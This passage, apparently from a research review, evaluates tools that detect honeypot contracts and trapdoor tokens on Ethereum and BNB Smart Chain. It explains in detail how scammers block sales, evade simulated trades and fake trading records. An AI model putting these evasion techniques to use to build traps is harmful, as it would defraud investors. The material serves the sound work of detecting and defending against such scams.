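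TrapdoorAnalyser then labels the token a trapdoor if the sale failed and the error log leads to one of the suspicious variables. In one example, the log showed that the sale had stopped at a check involving a variable named "_safeOwner", which the code search had already picked out as part of an address list. The tool labels a token a non-trapdoor if it passes the trade test and its code contains no suspicious variables, and labels every other token "unknown".

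Huynh and colleagues applied this procedure to the tokens on the second version of Uniswap up to January 2023. About 101,000 had source code. They labeled 11,943 as trapdoor tokens, including the 1,859 they had already found by hand, and 18,548 as non-trapdoor tokens. Roughly 70,000 tokens with source code remained unlabeled, so 11,943 is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total number of traps.

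They then ran GoPlus on the labelled tokens and counted a trapdoor token as found if GoPlus reported at least one relevant risk in its code. GoPlus found 7,172 of the 11,943 trapdoor tokens (60%) and reported none of these risks in the 18,548 non-trapdoor tokens.

TrapdoorAnalyser scored 100% on the same tokens, but this means very little because its own output supplied most of the labels. Any trap it failed to recognise went into the unknown group and could not lower its score. The comparison is more informative about GoPlus, though it still leaves out every trap that TrapdoorAnalyser could not explain.

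For a fairer test, Huynh and colleagues manually read the code of the 290 tokens in the unknown group whose addresses ended in "df". They recorded which kinds of suspicious code each token contained and checked whether the two tools found them.

| Suspicious code | Tokens that contain it | Found by TrapdoorAnalyser | Found by GoPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved or blocked addresses | 211 | 211 | 188 |
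| Switch that suspends trading | 182 | 178 | 107 |
| Adjustable limit on the size of a transfer | 205 | 204 | 150 |
| Adjustable trading fee | 137 | 137 | 132 |
| Sale that starts a second transfer, which is bound to fail | 6 | 6 | no equivalent check |

Across the four kinds of code that both tools look for, TrapdoorAnalyser found 730 of 735 cases (99%) and GoPlus found 577 (79%). Neither raised a false alarm. GoPlus relies on known patterns and missed some cases where the token's author had given a variable a misleading name. TrapdoorAnalyser follows what a variable does during a transfer, whatever its name.

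This test is better than the first but has two weaknesses. The people who built TrapdoorAnalyser also decided what counted as suspicious code. And the test measures whether a tool finds code that could block a sale, not whether the token ever trapped anyone.

### Four tools and two sets of tokens

Cernera and colleagues tested HoneyCheck against independent labels, using the 1,859 trapdoor tokens that Huynh and colleagues had identified by hand. For each token, they copied the chain as it stood just after somebody first put money into the token's pool. They also ran Honeypot.is and GoPlus on these tokens and on their own Telegram collection.

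| Tool | Flagged among the 1,859 hand-labelled tokens | Flagged among the 1,492 Telegram tokens that HoneyCheck classed as traps |
|---|---|---|
| HoneyCheck | 1,676 (90.2%) | 1,492 (by definition) |
| Honeypot.is | 1,620 (87.1%) | 856 (57%) |
| GoPlus | 1,107 (59.6%) | 138 (9%) |

HoneyCheck chose the tokens in the last column, so that column has the same problem as TrapdoorAnalyser's perfect score. The middle column is a better comparison, and HoneyCheck is only slightly ahead of Honeypot.is there. GoPlus's 59.6% is close to the 60% from the earlier study, but Huynh and colleagues counted any relevant risk that GoPlus reported, while Cernera and colleagues counted the tokens it identified as honeypots.

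To look for false alarms, Cernera and colleagues ran HoneyCheck on 967 tokens from the official list of PancakeSwap, a large exchange whose staff review the entries. HoneyCheck flagged none of them. If the 967 were a random sample from a larger group of honest tokens, this would suggest a false-alarm rate below about 0.3% for that group.

New and obscure tokens could be harder to classify. Huynh and colleagues had already objected to using well-known tokens as harmless examples, since a detector may learn to tell traps only from popular tokens. HoneyCheck does not learn from examples, so it avoids part of this problem. But an honest project's token could fail a simulated trade if the project keeps trading closed until an early sale to selected investors ends, and a list of established tokens would contain few such cases.

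### Testing yesterday's token today

Honeypot.is did much worse on the Telegram tokens than on the hand-labelled ones. Cernera and colleagues found that timing explained much of the gap. The commercial tools test a token as it is now, while HoneyCheck tested each token as it was when people were buying it, sometimes years earlier.

In between, the scammer usually empties the pool, after which nobody can buy or sell the token, even in a simulation. The creator can also switch the restriction off once the scam is over, and the token then passes the test. Of the 636 tokens that HoneyCheck flagged and Honeypot.is did not, Honeypot.is rated 388 "unknown" and 221 "low risk". When Cernera and colleagues looked at some of these cases, an empty pool often explained the "unknown" rating, and a restriction that was no longer active could explain the "low risk" rating.

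This account does not explain why Honeypot.is flagged 87.1% of the 1,859 hand-labelled tokens, whose pools are also empty. It probably did not flag them by simulating new trades. Honeypot.is also runs undisclosed checks, which may have worked better on the older tokens.

GoPlus also scored low because, according to its documentation, it gives no honeypot verdict on a contract without published source code. But Cernera and colleagues lacked source code for only 744 of their 2,121 tokens, so at least 610 of the 1,354 Telegram traps that GoPlus missed had code available.

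Anyone with a full archive of a blockchain can rebuild its state at any past block, which makes it possible to correct for timing. This matters to researchers who count scams, since several earlier studies relied on the commercial tools for their labels. A buyer instead needs to test the current state before a purchase, and HoneyCheck has a web page for this, but a successful test shows only that a sale would work now.

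### Restrictions that arrive after the purchase

Some creators wait until a victim has bought the token and then block that victim's address or take the tokens back. A simulated trade from a new account cannot reveal this, because the creator does not know the account exists and so does not act against it. Such blacklists account for some of the 183 hand-labelled tokens that HoneyCheck missed.

One remedy is to test with the addresses of people who have already bought. In *Why Trick Me*, Gan, Wang and Lin (2023) recorded the purchases in each pool, then simulated sales from the buyers' addresses in later blocks. They could use any address because a simulation doesn't change the real chain. They also monitored buyers' balances for tokens that left without the owner's permission. In their example, the creator of a token called LAYER set each buyer's balance to zero after the purchase, so the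 buyer had nothing to sell.

Honeypot.is offers a similar check. Besides simulating a trade, it reports how many existing holders cannot sell, and it issues its most serious warning if tokens have vanished from more than 10% of users' wallets.

Gan and colleagues applied their method to 10,000 randomly chosen Uniswap pools and flagged 8,443 of them, or 84%. Tokens left buyers' wallets without permission in 5,083 pools, sales failed in 5,104, and many pools had more than one problem. The 84% figure is hard to reconcile with that of Huynh and colleagues, who labelled only about 9% of the tokens they collected as trapdoors.

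The two studies err in opposite directions. Huynh and colleagues labelled a token only when they could trace a failed sale to a particular variable, and left most tokens unlabelled. Gan and colleagues flagged a pool if it had any of four problems, and did not report how many of their flags were correct. They acknowledge that their method cannot tell a scammer's blacklist from the one in USDC, a widely used dollar-backed token whose issuer can legitimately block addresses. The share of Uniswap tokens that are traps is therefore still very uncertain.

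Testing from buyers' addresses also works only after the harm has begun, so it can warn only later buyers. Gan and colleagues point out that their method can detect a blacklist only after it has at least one victim, and a delayed trap only after it has been switched on.

### Whether an unused power is a trap

The misses are more debatable when the token's creator never activated the restriction. Cernera and colleagues argue that these are not necessarily mistakes, since honest projects also have reasons to suspend trading. On this view, some of these tokens were mislabeled, and HoneyCheck was right not to flag them.

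Huynh and colleagues, by contrast, say they labeled each contract by reading it and checking its creator's past transactions to see whether the scam had gone through. They started from tokens that at least ten investors had bought and at most one holder had sold, which would be odd if everyone had been free to sell.

Timing could explain part of the disagreement. HoneyCheck tested these tokens just after their pools first received money, with a wait of ten seconds. A token whose creator allowed sales at first and blocked them a day later would have passed the test and still trapped buyers. But Cernera and colleagues inspected only a sample of the misses, and they do not report how many had each cause. HoneyCheck's recall on the list is 90.2% if the labels on all 183 missed tokens are correct, and 100% if none are.

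The answer matters beyond these 183 tokens because restrictive code is common. Of the 290 unlabelled tokens that Huynh and colleagues read, 211 had a list of approved or blocked addresses and 182 had a switch for suspending trade. If such code were enough to make a token a trap, most of the roughly 70,000 unlabelled tokens would probably be traps, and so would the well-known Lido DAO token.

The tools handle this differently. HoneyCheck ignores a power until somebody uses it. TrapdoorAnalyser does not label a token a non-trapdoor if its code contains a suspicious variable, even when sales work. GoPlus describes a token with a positive honeypot verdict as "definitely scam", and reports the ability to pause trading, block addresses or change fees as separate risks. It also tells users they can generally ignore its other warnings if a major centralised exchange has listed the token, which in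 effect leaves the exchange to judge intent.

GoPlus's approach seems the most useful of the three because it separates whether a contract blocks sales now from whether its creator could block them later. A simulated trade can answer the first question, which is about the contract's behaviour. The second is about its code and matters more to somebody who plans to hold the token for a month. Neither answer shows what the creator intends. A simulation can help with the second question if the tester already knows which function to try. Wu and colleagues, for example, make a transfer on a private copy, call the function that imposes the restriction, and then try the transfer again.

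### Why one sale can be enough

Despite these exceptions, buying and selling each token once exposed nine in ten of the traps on the hand-labelled list, which is remarkable given that about 10<sup>48</sup> addresses could have made the trades.

Suppose a trap blocks a share *p* of possible sellers, and each simulated trade comes from a randomly chosen seller. The chance that *n* trades all succeed and miss the trap is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. AquaDrops blocks everyone except its author, so *p* is almost 1 and a single trade is practically certain to expose it. If a token blocked only one seller in a million, a thousand trades would miss the trap 99.9% of the time.

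Scammers have a strong reason to keep *p* high, because every buyer who manages to sell takes ether out of the pool that the scammer hopes to collect. A trap that was rarely triggered would be much harder to find, but it would also let buyers withdraw most of the money. The scam works best when the trap is triggered by the action every victim takes to get their money back, and a tester knows in advance that this action is a sale.

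## Comparing a contract with a standard version

Somebody has to read a token's code to learn whether its creator could stop sales later. They can narrow the search by comparing the code with a trusted version of the same program and looking only at the differences, much as researchers compare a suspect language model with the model before fine-tuning. This method suits tokens because the public OpenZeppelin library has widely used versions of the standard functions. Users expect a transfer to move tokens and have no hidden effects.

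Wu and colleagues built their detector, TrapHunter, around this comparison. It finds where a token's source code differs from OpenZeppelin's, uses a language model to judge the purpose of each difference, and tests the suspicious ones with fork simulation.

### A flag in one function, a blocked sale in another

One of the scam tokens that Wu and colleagues examined works roughly like this:

```
transfer from A to B:
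    work out the fee for A and B
    move the tokens

work out the fee for A and B:
    if B is flagged:
        stop with "Can not sell this token"
    the fee is 0

flag or unflag an address:      (owner only)
    store the new setting
```

Every transfer works until the owner flags an address. Once the owner flags the exchange pool, every sale fails, because a sale is a transfer to the pool. The flag stops the owner's sales too, but the owner can remove it at any time.

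Without the unusually explicit error message, none of the three functions would look much like a trap. The first calculates a fee, as many legitimate tokens do. The second checks a stored setting but doesn't show who controls it. The third only stores a value, and in the real contract one of its inputs is named "_feeless", as if it granted an exemption from fees. A reader has to connect the second function with the third to see that the owner can stop sales at will.

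TrapHunter makes this connection in two stages. It first turns each function into a tree that records who may call it, the order of its steps, its decision points, and individual actions such as checking a condition or updating a stored value. Solidity offers several ways to write the same check, and the tree represents them all the same way, so differences in style don't count as departures from the standard.

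TrapHunter then lists the paths through the contract, each a chain of function calls. If a function on a path reads a stored value that another function can change, TrapHunter adds the link between the two functions to the path. In the example, the path for a transfer now includes the flag and the function that sets it. TrapHunter ignores a link if nobody outside the contract can call the function that changes the value.

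In a contract named BitDao, a function called "decreaseAllowance" can change a variable used by the check that can cancel a transfer. Many tokens use that name for a harmless function that lowers a spending limit, so a search for suspicious names would probably miss it.

*ContractLens* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another restriction spread over two functions. The Lucky Shiba token counts each holder's sales and never resets the count. Ordinary holders can sell only while their count is zero, so they can sell only once. The owner uses a second function to exempt chosen addresses. A simulation that buys some tokens and sells them all at once would not detect the restriction.

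### Judging what a departure is for

A contract may differ from the standard version because of a useful feature or a mistake. *SCRUTINEER* (2025) reports a token that uses a library component to cap its supply but creates its first tokens with the uncapped version of the same function, which bypasses the cap. This is a security flaw, but not necessarily fraud.

For each departure, TrapHunter gives the language model the function's tree, the path with its link, and descriptions of six kinds of trap. The model outputs yes or no for each kind, with a reason. TrapHunter repeats this three times, with different amounts of randomness, and uses the majority answer.

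TrapHunter then replays the suspicious paths on a copy of the chain. It calls the contract from test accounts and from addresses stored in the contract, such as the owner's, and takes some inputs from past transactions.

### Results on 269 contracts

Wu and colleagues tested TrapHunter on 269 trap contracts. Of these, 34 had caused recorded losses, 47 had no recorded losses, and 188 came from a public collection associated with an earlier tool, Pied-Piper. A contract can contain several kinds of trap, so the benchmark has 501 labelled samples. The figures below are averages over the language models DeepSeek-v3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

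| Kind of trap | What it does | Samples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer restriction | Blocks chosen transfers, such as sales | 224 | 90% | 92% |
| Infinite mint | Creates new tokens without limit | 111 | 92% | 84% |
| Tax manipulation | Changes the fee on transfers | 71 | 95% | 76% |
| Balance tampering | Rewrites a holder's balance directly | 59 | 28% | 80% |
| Infinite burn | Destroys other people's tokens | 20 | 68% | 68% |
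| Fake logs | Records transfers that do not match the balances | 16 | 52% | 83% |
| All | | 501 | 81.8% | 85.4% |

The overall precision overstates how often alarms were correct. It weights each kind of trap by its number of samples rather than its number of alarms, and balance tampering produced a great many alarms. GPT-5's reported precision is 83%, but the published figures imply that only about 74% of its alarms were correct.

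The benchmark also contains no harmless contracts, so a false alarm there only means that the tool reported the wrong kind of trap. A smaller test on 48 recent Ethereum contracts is more informative about false alarms. Wu and colleagues judged 25 of them malicious by reading the code, and TrapHunter flagged all 25, along with 6 of the other 23. A false-alarm rate of about one in four would be a nuisance for anyone screening new tokens, though 23 contracts are too few for a firm estimate.

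Surprisingly, more than half of those 48 contracts counted as malicious, perhaps because the labels include powers that no owner had abused. Miao and colleagues explicitly call a contract malicious if its code could do the harm, whether or not anybody has used it, and two-thirds of their 32,141 contracts meet that definition.

### Tools with fixed patterns

Wu and colleagues compared TrapHunter with two tools that look for predefined patterns. Pied-Piper searches for privileged functions that can, for example, freeze accounts or destroy tokens, and uses generated transactions to filter out false alarms. *CRPWarner* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has rules for detecting minting, blocked sales and the taking of holders' tokens. Its rule for blocked sales requires both a stored variable that can stop transfers and an owner-only function that can change that variable. CRPWarner therefore makes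 the same kind of link between functions as TrapHunter, but only for patterns written into its rules.

Pied-Piper's recall was 56% and CRPWarner's 41%, each an unweighted average over the three kinds of trap on which Wu and colleagues scored the tool. TrapHunter averaged 82% on Pied-Piper's three kinds and 79% on CRPWarner's. CRPWarner has a rule for minting and none for burning, yet the published results include its score for burning and none for minting. Two rows may be swapped, but correcting them would not close the gap with TrapHunter.

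CRPWarner had done much better in its developers' own test, with a recall of 86% on 69 contracts. But those contracts came from the same collection of scams that Lin and colleagues had studied to write its rules. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that scammers can evade fixed patterns by modifying their functions.

Pattern-based results also depend heavily on what the people who write the patterns choose to count as a problem. Pied-Piper reported 189 problems among 13,484 token contracts. Lin and colleagues ran CRPWarner on the same contracts and flagged 4,168. They checked a sample of these alarms and found that about 85% were correct by their definition.

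The older tools sometimes match or beat the newer ones on speed or precision. Pied-Piper took about 10 seconds per contract, while TrapHunter took between 2.5 and 15 minutes, depending on the language model it used.

### Five million transactions without a reader

Wu and colleagues removed one part of TrapHunter at a time and ran the rest on the same benchmark to see what each part contributes. They used GPT-5 in every version that still had a language model. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

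| Kind of trap | Complete | Without trees | Without links between functions | Without the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer restriction | 91% / 93% | 84% / 80% | 78% / 89% | 99% / 72% |
| Infinite mint | 92% / 88% | 59% / 49% | 51% / 42% | 100% / 36% |
| Tax manipulation | 98% / 76% | 34% / 62% | 32% / 26% | 100% / 2% |
| Balance tampering | 31% / 80% | 21% / 88% | 23% / 84% | 100% / 28% |
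| Infinite burn | 67% / 60% | 26% / 26% | 21% / 17% | 100% / 35% |
| Fake logs | 62% / 100% | 8% / 75% | 8% / 88% | 100% / 100% |
| All | 83% / 87% | 58% / 71% | 58% / 65% | 99% / 50% |

Without the trees, the language model worked from raw source code, and its precision fell for every kind of trap. Removing the links hurt most where the trap depends on two functions. Recall on tax manipulation, for example, fell from 76% to 26%. In that trap, a transfer function that reads a fee looks ordinary unless the model is also given the function that lets the owner raise the fee to any level.

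The method in the last column uses brute force instead of reading the contract. Wu and colleagues treated every path as suspect, generated more than five million transactions per contract, and raised an alarm only when a trap's effect appeared. Almost every alarm was therefore correct, but the method missed half the traps and nearly all the tax manipulation.

The main problem was probably that most random transactions come from the wrong account, contain a useless value or arrive in the wrong order. To expose a tax trap, a tester has to make a transfer, use an authorized account to change the fee, repeat the transfer, and compare the amounts that arrive. The number of attempts probably mattered less, since a contract with 30 callable functions has only 27,000 possible sequences of three calls. Brute force found all 16 fake logs, which need less preparation because one transaction can show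 that the log doesn't match the balances.

GPT-5 flagged 436 of the 501 samples, which gives the complete system a recall of 87%, but the replay confirmed only 373. Wu and colleagues count the other 63 as found traps when they calculate recall, then describe them as false alarms in their discussion. If they are false alarms, recall is 74%. That is also the fairer figure to compare with brute force's 50%, because both then count only traps with a demonstrated effect.

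The gap remains large for tax manipulation, where replay confirmed 45 of the 71 samples (63%) and brute force confirmed 2%. Both methods run transactions, but for replay a language model had already identified the function to call and the effect to look for. Part of the gap may also be due to brute force running in a local test environment without the token's exchange pool and past settings, which a copy of the real chain would have included.

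A tester already knows to try a sale when the trap is active. If the owner hasn't set the trap yet, someone first has to work out which action would set it, and they can do this by reading the code to understand its purpose.

### Where reading for purpose fails

GPT-5 missed 65 samples, Gemini 55 and DeepSeek 99, and all three missed the same 27. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only one or two. Using several models therefore protects a buyer less than their separate scores suggest. One reason may be that all three depend on the same list of paths. For 20 of GPT-5's misses, TrapHunter had produced no path through the trap, so no model could have detected it.

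Language models can also give too much weight to the names in a contract's code. In *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of nearly identical contracts, one with a programming flaw and one without. Replacing names that hinted at the flaw with neutral ones lowered the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed contracts they caught and the share of sound ones they left alone) by about 8 percentage points. A scammer, however, picks names that draw attention away from the flaw. TrapHunter's trees remove some of the influence of names, but Wu and colleagues still count the model's ability to interpret variable names as an advantage.

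*The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) found that models reading bytecode sometimes correctly described a hidden way to empty a contract but then called it harmless. In a small subset, the models found 42% of such mechanisms from bytecode and 98% from source code. TrapHunter needs source code, which most contracts lack.

The comparison also works only if the trap is in the contract being examined. Wu and colleagues excluded contracts whose malicious logic sits mainly in another contract, because the other contract's source code is often unavailable. CRPWarner works from bytecode but has similar trouble with proxies, which are contracts that forward each call to a second contract that the owner may be able to replace. Lin and colleagues treat every proxy as a risk and leave the decision to the user.

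New kinds of trap are also hard to detect. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations as it read contracts. With one of the models they used, accuracy was about 91% on familiar kinds of trap and 74% on kinds left out of training, where guessing would have given 50%. TrapHunter does not learn from labelled contracts in this way, but it checks for only six kinds of trap, so it could miss a seventh kind even if all six checks gave correct results.

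Balance tampering shows that comparing code with a standard can't always distinguish traps from legitimate code. Only 28% of these alarms were correct, because some legitimate tokens also change balances outside ordinary transfers, for instance to pay rewards or to adjust every holder's balance when the supply changes. Replaying the path may not rule out these false alarms, because the test confirms balance tampering if a function rewrites a balance without logging a transfer, and a legitimate token could do that too. Whether the function is a trap depends on what the owner has promised the holders, which may not be in the code.

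## How contract authors respond to detection

A detector that works today may miss more traps next year if scammers learn what it looks for. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because scammers do not explain why they change their contracts, and a trick that appears after a detector's release may have another cause.

The closest thing to a record of how contract authors respond to detection is what they did after other users posted warnings. Etherscan lets visitors comment on a contract, and Torres and colleagues found comments on 87 of their 282 confirmed honeypots, mostly warnings of a trap. In 21 cases, the author withdrew the bait after a comment appeared, with a median delay of 22 hours and once within 34 minutes. But authors gave up on about 54% of all the honeypots without catching anybody, typically within three days, so some of the 21 would probably have withdrawn the bait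 that week anyway.

Authors who tried again seldom changed their method. Of the 53 who deployed at least two honeypots, 42 used copies of a single type.

The honeypots that HoneyBadger missed were not necessarily written in response to it. In *An Ever-evolving Game*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues searched 420 million Ethereum transactions up to March 2019 and found 51 profitable honeypots that HoneyBadger had not reported. In 38 of them, the author attached a payment to the call that changed the contract's password, then took the payment back. HoneyBadger missed these because its rule for hidden state updates only matches changes made without a payment. Four others had hidden code that blocked the victim's withdrawal, a variant that the rule for hidden transfers does not cover. Seven used known tricks but fell outside the dates of HoneyBadger's scan. The last two promised savers high interest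 but left them little or no time to withdraw, a trick that Zhou and colleagues call "racing time".

HoneyBadger became public about a month before these data end, so most of the 51 contracts probably predate it. They reveal gaps in its rules, but the rules could miss a contract even if its author didn't know about them. Defenders adapted more clearly, since Norouzi later extended HoneyBadger with rules for racing time and the Cyrillic "e" trick.

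### Tricks that ended when the platform changed

Some tricks stopped working for reasons unrelated to any detector. The hidden transfer, for example, used a run of spaces to push code out of view, which worked only because Etherscan's window did not wrap long lines. Torres and colleagues described that window in the past tense in 2019, which suggests it had already changed.

Four of the eight honeypot techniques relied on quirks of the Solidity compiler, and its developers have removed all four. Version 0.4.12 fixed the bug that dropped an empty string from a list of arguments. Version 0.5.0, released in November 2018, rejects the uninitialised records that overwrote a secret number, and no longer accepts the keyword that produced a counter stuck below 256. Since version 0.6.0, a contract cannot declare its own "owner" variable if it already inherits one.

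These fixes do not affect contracts already on the chain, and an author can still choose an old compiler. But Etherscan shows the compiler version next to the source code, so an outdated one might make a careful reader suspicious.

Compiler updates could not end traps that rely on an owner's special powers, because those powers are ordinary code. In *An Empirical Study of Backdoor Attacks on Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Yanai, Nishida and Unagami ran Pied-Piper and CRPWarner on contracts deployed up to May 2024. At least one of the tools flagged 46.8% of the contracts written for Solidity 0.8, the newest series, and 42.2% of those written for 0.4. The tools flag powers that an owner could abuse, so these figures greatly overstate the share of scams, but they suggest that such powers remained common. More than 90% of the 0.8 contracts that could disable transfers also contained another kind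 of suspicious power.

### Traps that pass a test

Developers can try out a contract on a public test network, which works like Ethereum but uses worthless currency. Torres and colleagues describe a honeypot that takes advantage of this. Its hidden code blocked withdrawals only once the chain had passed block 5,040,270, which the test networks had not reached. A cautious victim who rehearsed the attack on a test network would have received the money, then lost a real deposit on the main network.

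The block-number check has no apparent purpose except to distinguish test runs from real use, which is good evidence that the contract's author had testers in mind. A test on a private copy of the main chain would have exposed the trap, because the copy keeps the real block number.

The tokens that allow a sale only in the first seconds after a purchase provide similar evidence. Cernera and colleagues call this an anti-simulation mechanism, and it has no obvious honest purpose. Of the tricks in these studies, this one looks most like a response to a kind of detector, although nobody has shown which tool prompted it or when.

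In *Targeting the Weakest Link*, Ivanov, Lou and colleagues (2021) designed six attacks that stay dormant during testing and become active only in the final deployment. In one, each withdrawal first sends a small fee to a fixed address where the author can later deploy a second contract. The author can calculate this address in advance because Ethereum derives a new contract's address from its author's account and the number of transactions that account has sent. During testing, the address accepts payments like any ordinary account, so withdrawals work. The author later deploys a contract there that refuses payments. The fee payment then fails, which cancels the whole withdrawal and leaves the users' deposits where the author can take them.

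The code users inspected never changes in this attack. A simulated withdrawal would succeed until the second contract appeared, and users can't tell from the first contract's bytecode who will control the fee address.

Three of the other attacks use characters that look alike but have different codes. Ivanov and colleagues knew of no earlier attack of this kind inside a program's source code, though Camino and colleagues had already found the honeypot with the Cyrillic letter. Ivanov and colleagues also searched 85,656 open-source contracts and found 1,027 that somebody could use directly for one of the six attacks. They invented the attacks themselves, so this count doesn't measure how often anyone has used them.

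Some traps target people who rely on automated tools. Mueller and Luca presented a program called Scrooge McEtherface in *The Ether Wars Exploits counter exploits and honeypots* at the DEF CON security conference in August 2019. It uses symbolic execution to find contracts that an outsider can empty in up to three transactions, then constructs the attack automatically. Its users don't need to understand the contracts they attack, which makes them attractive victims for anyone who can build a contract that the program mistakes for a vulnerable one.

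The abstract for ConsenSys Diligence's talk *The Ether Wars* (2019) mentions possible honeypots that "counter-exploit" bots that attack contracts, and the possibility that someone might cheat those honeypots in turn. The slides give almost no detail about how these honeypots work, but they describe how one bot, Scrooge McEtherface, can send its attack through a wrapper that cancels everything if the attack fails. Against a honeypot that takes the deposit and refuses the payout in the same transaction, the bot would lose only the network fee.

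### Code written to mislead its readers

Honeypot contract authors want people to read the code and feel superior to whoever wrote it, while trapdoor token authors would prefer that nobody read theirs closely. Schmidt, in *Smart Contract Honeypots for Profit (and probably Fun)*, observed that honeypots are almost always made to look like a beginner's work, which makes the supposed mistake believable.

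Huynh and colleagues list many ways contract authors discourage close reading of their code. Some give the variable that stops trading a one-letter name such as "i", so that a search for it returns hundreds of irrelevant results. Others name a list of blocked investors as if it contained only trading bots, or leave the error message blank so that a seller cannot tell why the sale failed.

A trap can also look like a programming error. The creator of the token CPP4U raised its selling fee from 0 to 1,000%, or ten times the amount of the sale. Subtracting that fee from the sale gives a negative number, which the contract's variable cannot hold. The transaction then stops with an overflow error, which an investor might blame on a careless programmer.

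ELONAJA has a more elaborate trap. Its contract contains a list of banned trading bots. The creator added some bots to it, but the eighth address on the list is the token contract's own. Each sale causes the contract to destroy some of its own tokens, which requires a transfer from the contract's address. The ban blocks this transfer, which cancels the sale. An investor who checked the list would not find their own address on it and might expect to be able to sell.

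Contract authors also conceal traps by spreading out the code. Some divide the calculation of a fee among several nested functions, while others put the trap in a separate contract. The token Elongate Deluxe calls a contract named "botProtection", whose source code is unavailable, using numerical codes instead of readable function names. An investigator has to find the second contract's address in the transaction history and reconstruct its logic from bytecode.

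Many investors also check whether the creator has given up ownership of the contract, since nobody can use an owner's powers if there is no owner. Scammers exploit this check as well. The creator of DYDZ publicly renounced ownership, but had first given another address control of the token. A tool that checks only the official owner would miss that address's control.

Most of these tricks are meant to fool people reading the code and programs that search for familiar patterns. They don't stop a simulated sale from revealing a restriction that is already active. False renouncement is different because it hides the creator's ability to impose a restriction later.

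Some scammers avoid token scanners by persuading victims to set up the contract themselves. Nethermind's *Crypto Scam Exposed* (2024) describes YouTube advertisements, one promising $2,700 a day, that teach viewers to build an "arbitrage bot", a program that supposedly profits from price differences. The contract steals whatever the viewer sends to it. If the viewer deploys it, the chain records the victim as its creator, which could mislead a detector such as HoneyVader that uses the deployment to identify who stands to profit. A tester also cannot try a sale, because there is no exchange pool.

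### Faked trading records

Scammers can also fake a token's trading history. An investor who cannot read code might check that history and assume that a token many people have sold must be sellable. Cernera and colleagues found such faking when they reconstructed the VAULT scheme of 11 October 2022.

That morning, VAULT's creator sent money to four new addresses, created the token and its pool, and approved the four addresses for trading. Shortly after 13:00, the creator began making 30 small trades, alternately buying and selling, to make the token look active and easy to sell. A Telegram channel announced the token at 14:00, and outsiders rushed to buy. From 14:05, the four insider addresses made much larger purchases, which pushed up the price. They sold everything about 15 minutes later, and the price collapsed.

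The result looked like an ordinary pump-and-dump, a scheme in which organisers drive up a price and sell to latecomers. The channel's administrator posted a chart advertising a 2,000% gain and deleted the token's address from the announcement, supposedly to protect latecomers. Subscribers could blame their losses on being too slow and try again with the next token. The creator emptied the pool just before 18:00 and used the proceeds to launch another token with the same blocking code. Cernera and colleagues traced 27 connected schemes over 45 days, which made a total profit of $80,069.

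Across all the trap schemes in the study, insiders made up 10.6% of the trading addresses but 72.5% of purchases and 92.6% of sales by value. Outsiders bought tokens worth $10.3 million and sold only $1.3 million. Anyone who could separate the two groups would see the problem immediately, but the combined record of $37.6 million in purchases and $17.9 million in sales looks much less suspicious.

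This kind of deception costs very little. On Uniswap, the 0.3% trading fee goes to whoever supplied the pool's reserves. A creator who supplied all the reserves and trades with themselves gets the fee back and pays only for the transactions. In the 18 schemes where the organisers lost money, usually because too few outsiders bought the token, the average loss was $10, including the cost of deploying the contract, creating the pool and faking the trades.

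Insider trading could seriously weaken classifiers that learn from transactions. Huynh and colleagues trained several, partly to handle tokens without source code, and reported very high accuracy. But their first sample of trapdoor tokens excluded any token that more than one holder had sold, which would rule out a token traded like VAULT. Their larger training set, which TrapdoorAnalyser labelled, depends less on this rule. Even so, a classifier that treats frequent sales as a sign of safety would be easy to fool.

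Other features of the record are harder to fake. VAULT's four insiders had no earlier transactions and received their money from the creator, whose calls to the contract included their addresses. A classifier could exclude such accounts and count only sales by apparent strangers. Cernera and colleagues also followed the organisers' profits through up to two transfers and connected about 63% of the trap schemes to at least one other. They could not trace money past an exchange or another service that pools customers' funds, so an organiser could prevent tracing by sending the profits through one.

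### What the schemes earned

The later schemes had much more money at stake than the early honeypots.

| | Honeypot contracts (Torres and colleagues) | Telegram token traps (Cernera and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2017 to October 2018 | May 2021 to January 2025 |
| Blockchain | Ethereum | Almost all on BNB Smart Chain |
| Number of schemes | 282 | 2,629 |
| Share that succeeded | About 37% caught a victim | 99.3% made a profit |
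| Total profit | $90,118 | About $7.1 million |
| Average per scheme | About $320 | About $2,700 |

The two columns describe different populations, so the table does not show that scammers got better at the same fraud. Torres and colleagues counted every honeypot they could confirm, including those nobody noticed. Cernera and colleagues started with tokens that a Telegram channel had promoted to its subscribers, so each scheme already had an audience.

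Profit also explains the largest change in the Telegram data better than detection does. Almost 95% of the genuine pump-and-dumps took place before June 2022, and from the middle of that year nearly all the schemes were traps. Anybody can sell first in a genuine pump-and-dump, and only about 60% of early investors made money, with an average gain of $481. A trap removes the competition to sell first. Cernera and colleagues suggest that newer channels chose traps because they paid better, and nothing in the timing indicates that a detector caused the change.

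High profits give organisers money to spend on disguise, but most of them apparently saw no need. An immediate test sale would have exposed nearly three-quarters of the trap tokens. Free tools for this test existed during at least part of the period. The organisers probably relied mainly on haste, because the channels told subscribers to buy within moments of the announcement.

### What evasion costs

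Whether a disguise is worth a scammer's effort depends on what the detector measures. Scammers can very easily change names, code layout and the creator's address, and can fake trading volume nearly as easily. A detector that relies on the first three will probably not stay effective for long.

Obfuscation, which makes a program harder to analyse without changing what it does, can be more effective, depending on the method. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) used a public tool called BiAn to change the layout and data handling of 67 vulnerable contracts. Mythril, a scanner based on symbolic execution, still detected vulnerabilities in every one. The paper reports that scrambling the control flow (the jumps between instructions) does prevent existing tools from working correctly, and that this method is common among bots that profit from the order of transactions.

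*Following Devils' Footprint* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. It used BiAn, including its control-flow mode, to obfuscate 20 contracts that attack other contracts by manipulating prices, and its detector, SmartCat, missed none of them. But with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. And because BiAn works on source code, the test doesn't cover an author who scrambles the bytecode directly. *ScamDetect* (2025) proposes a scam detector meant to withstand control-flow obfuscation but has no results so far.

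None of these experiments involved honeypots or trapdoor tokens, where obfuscation has limits. Honeypot contracts need readable code to attract victims. Trapdoor tokens don't, but the sales they block still fail after the code is obfuscated.

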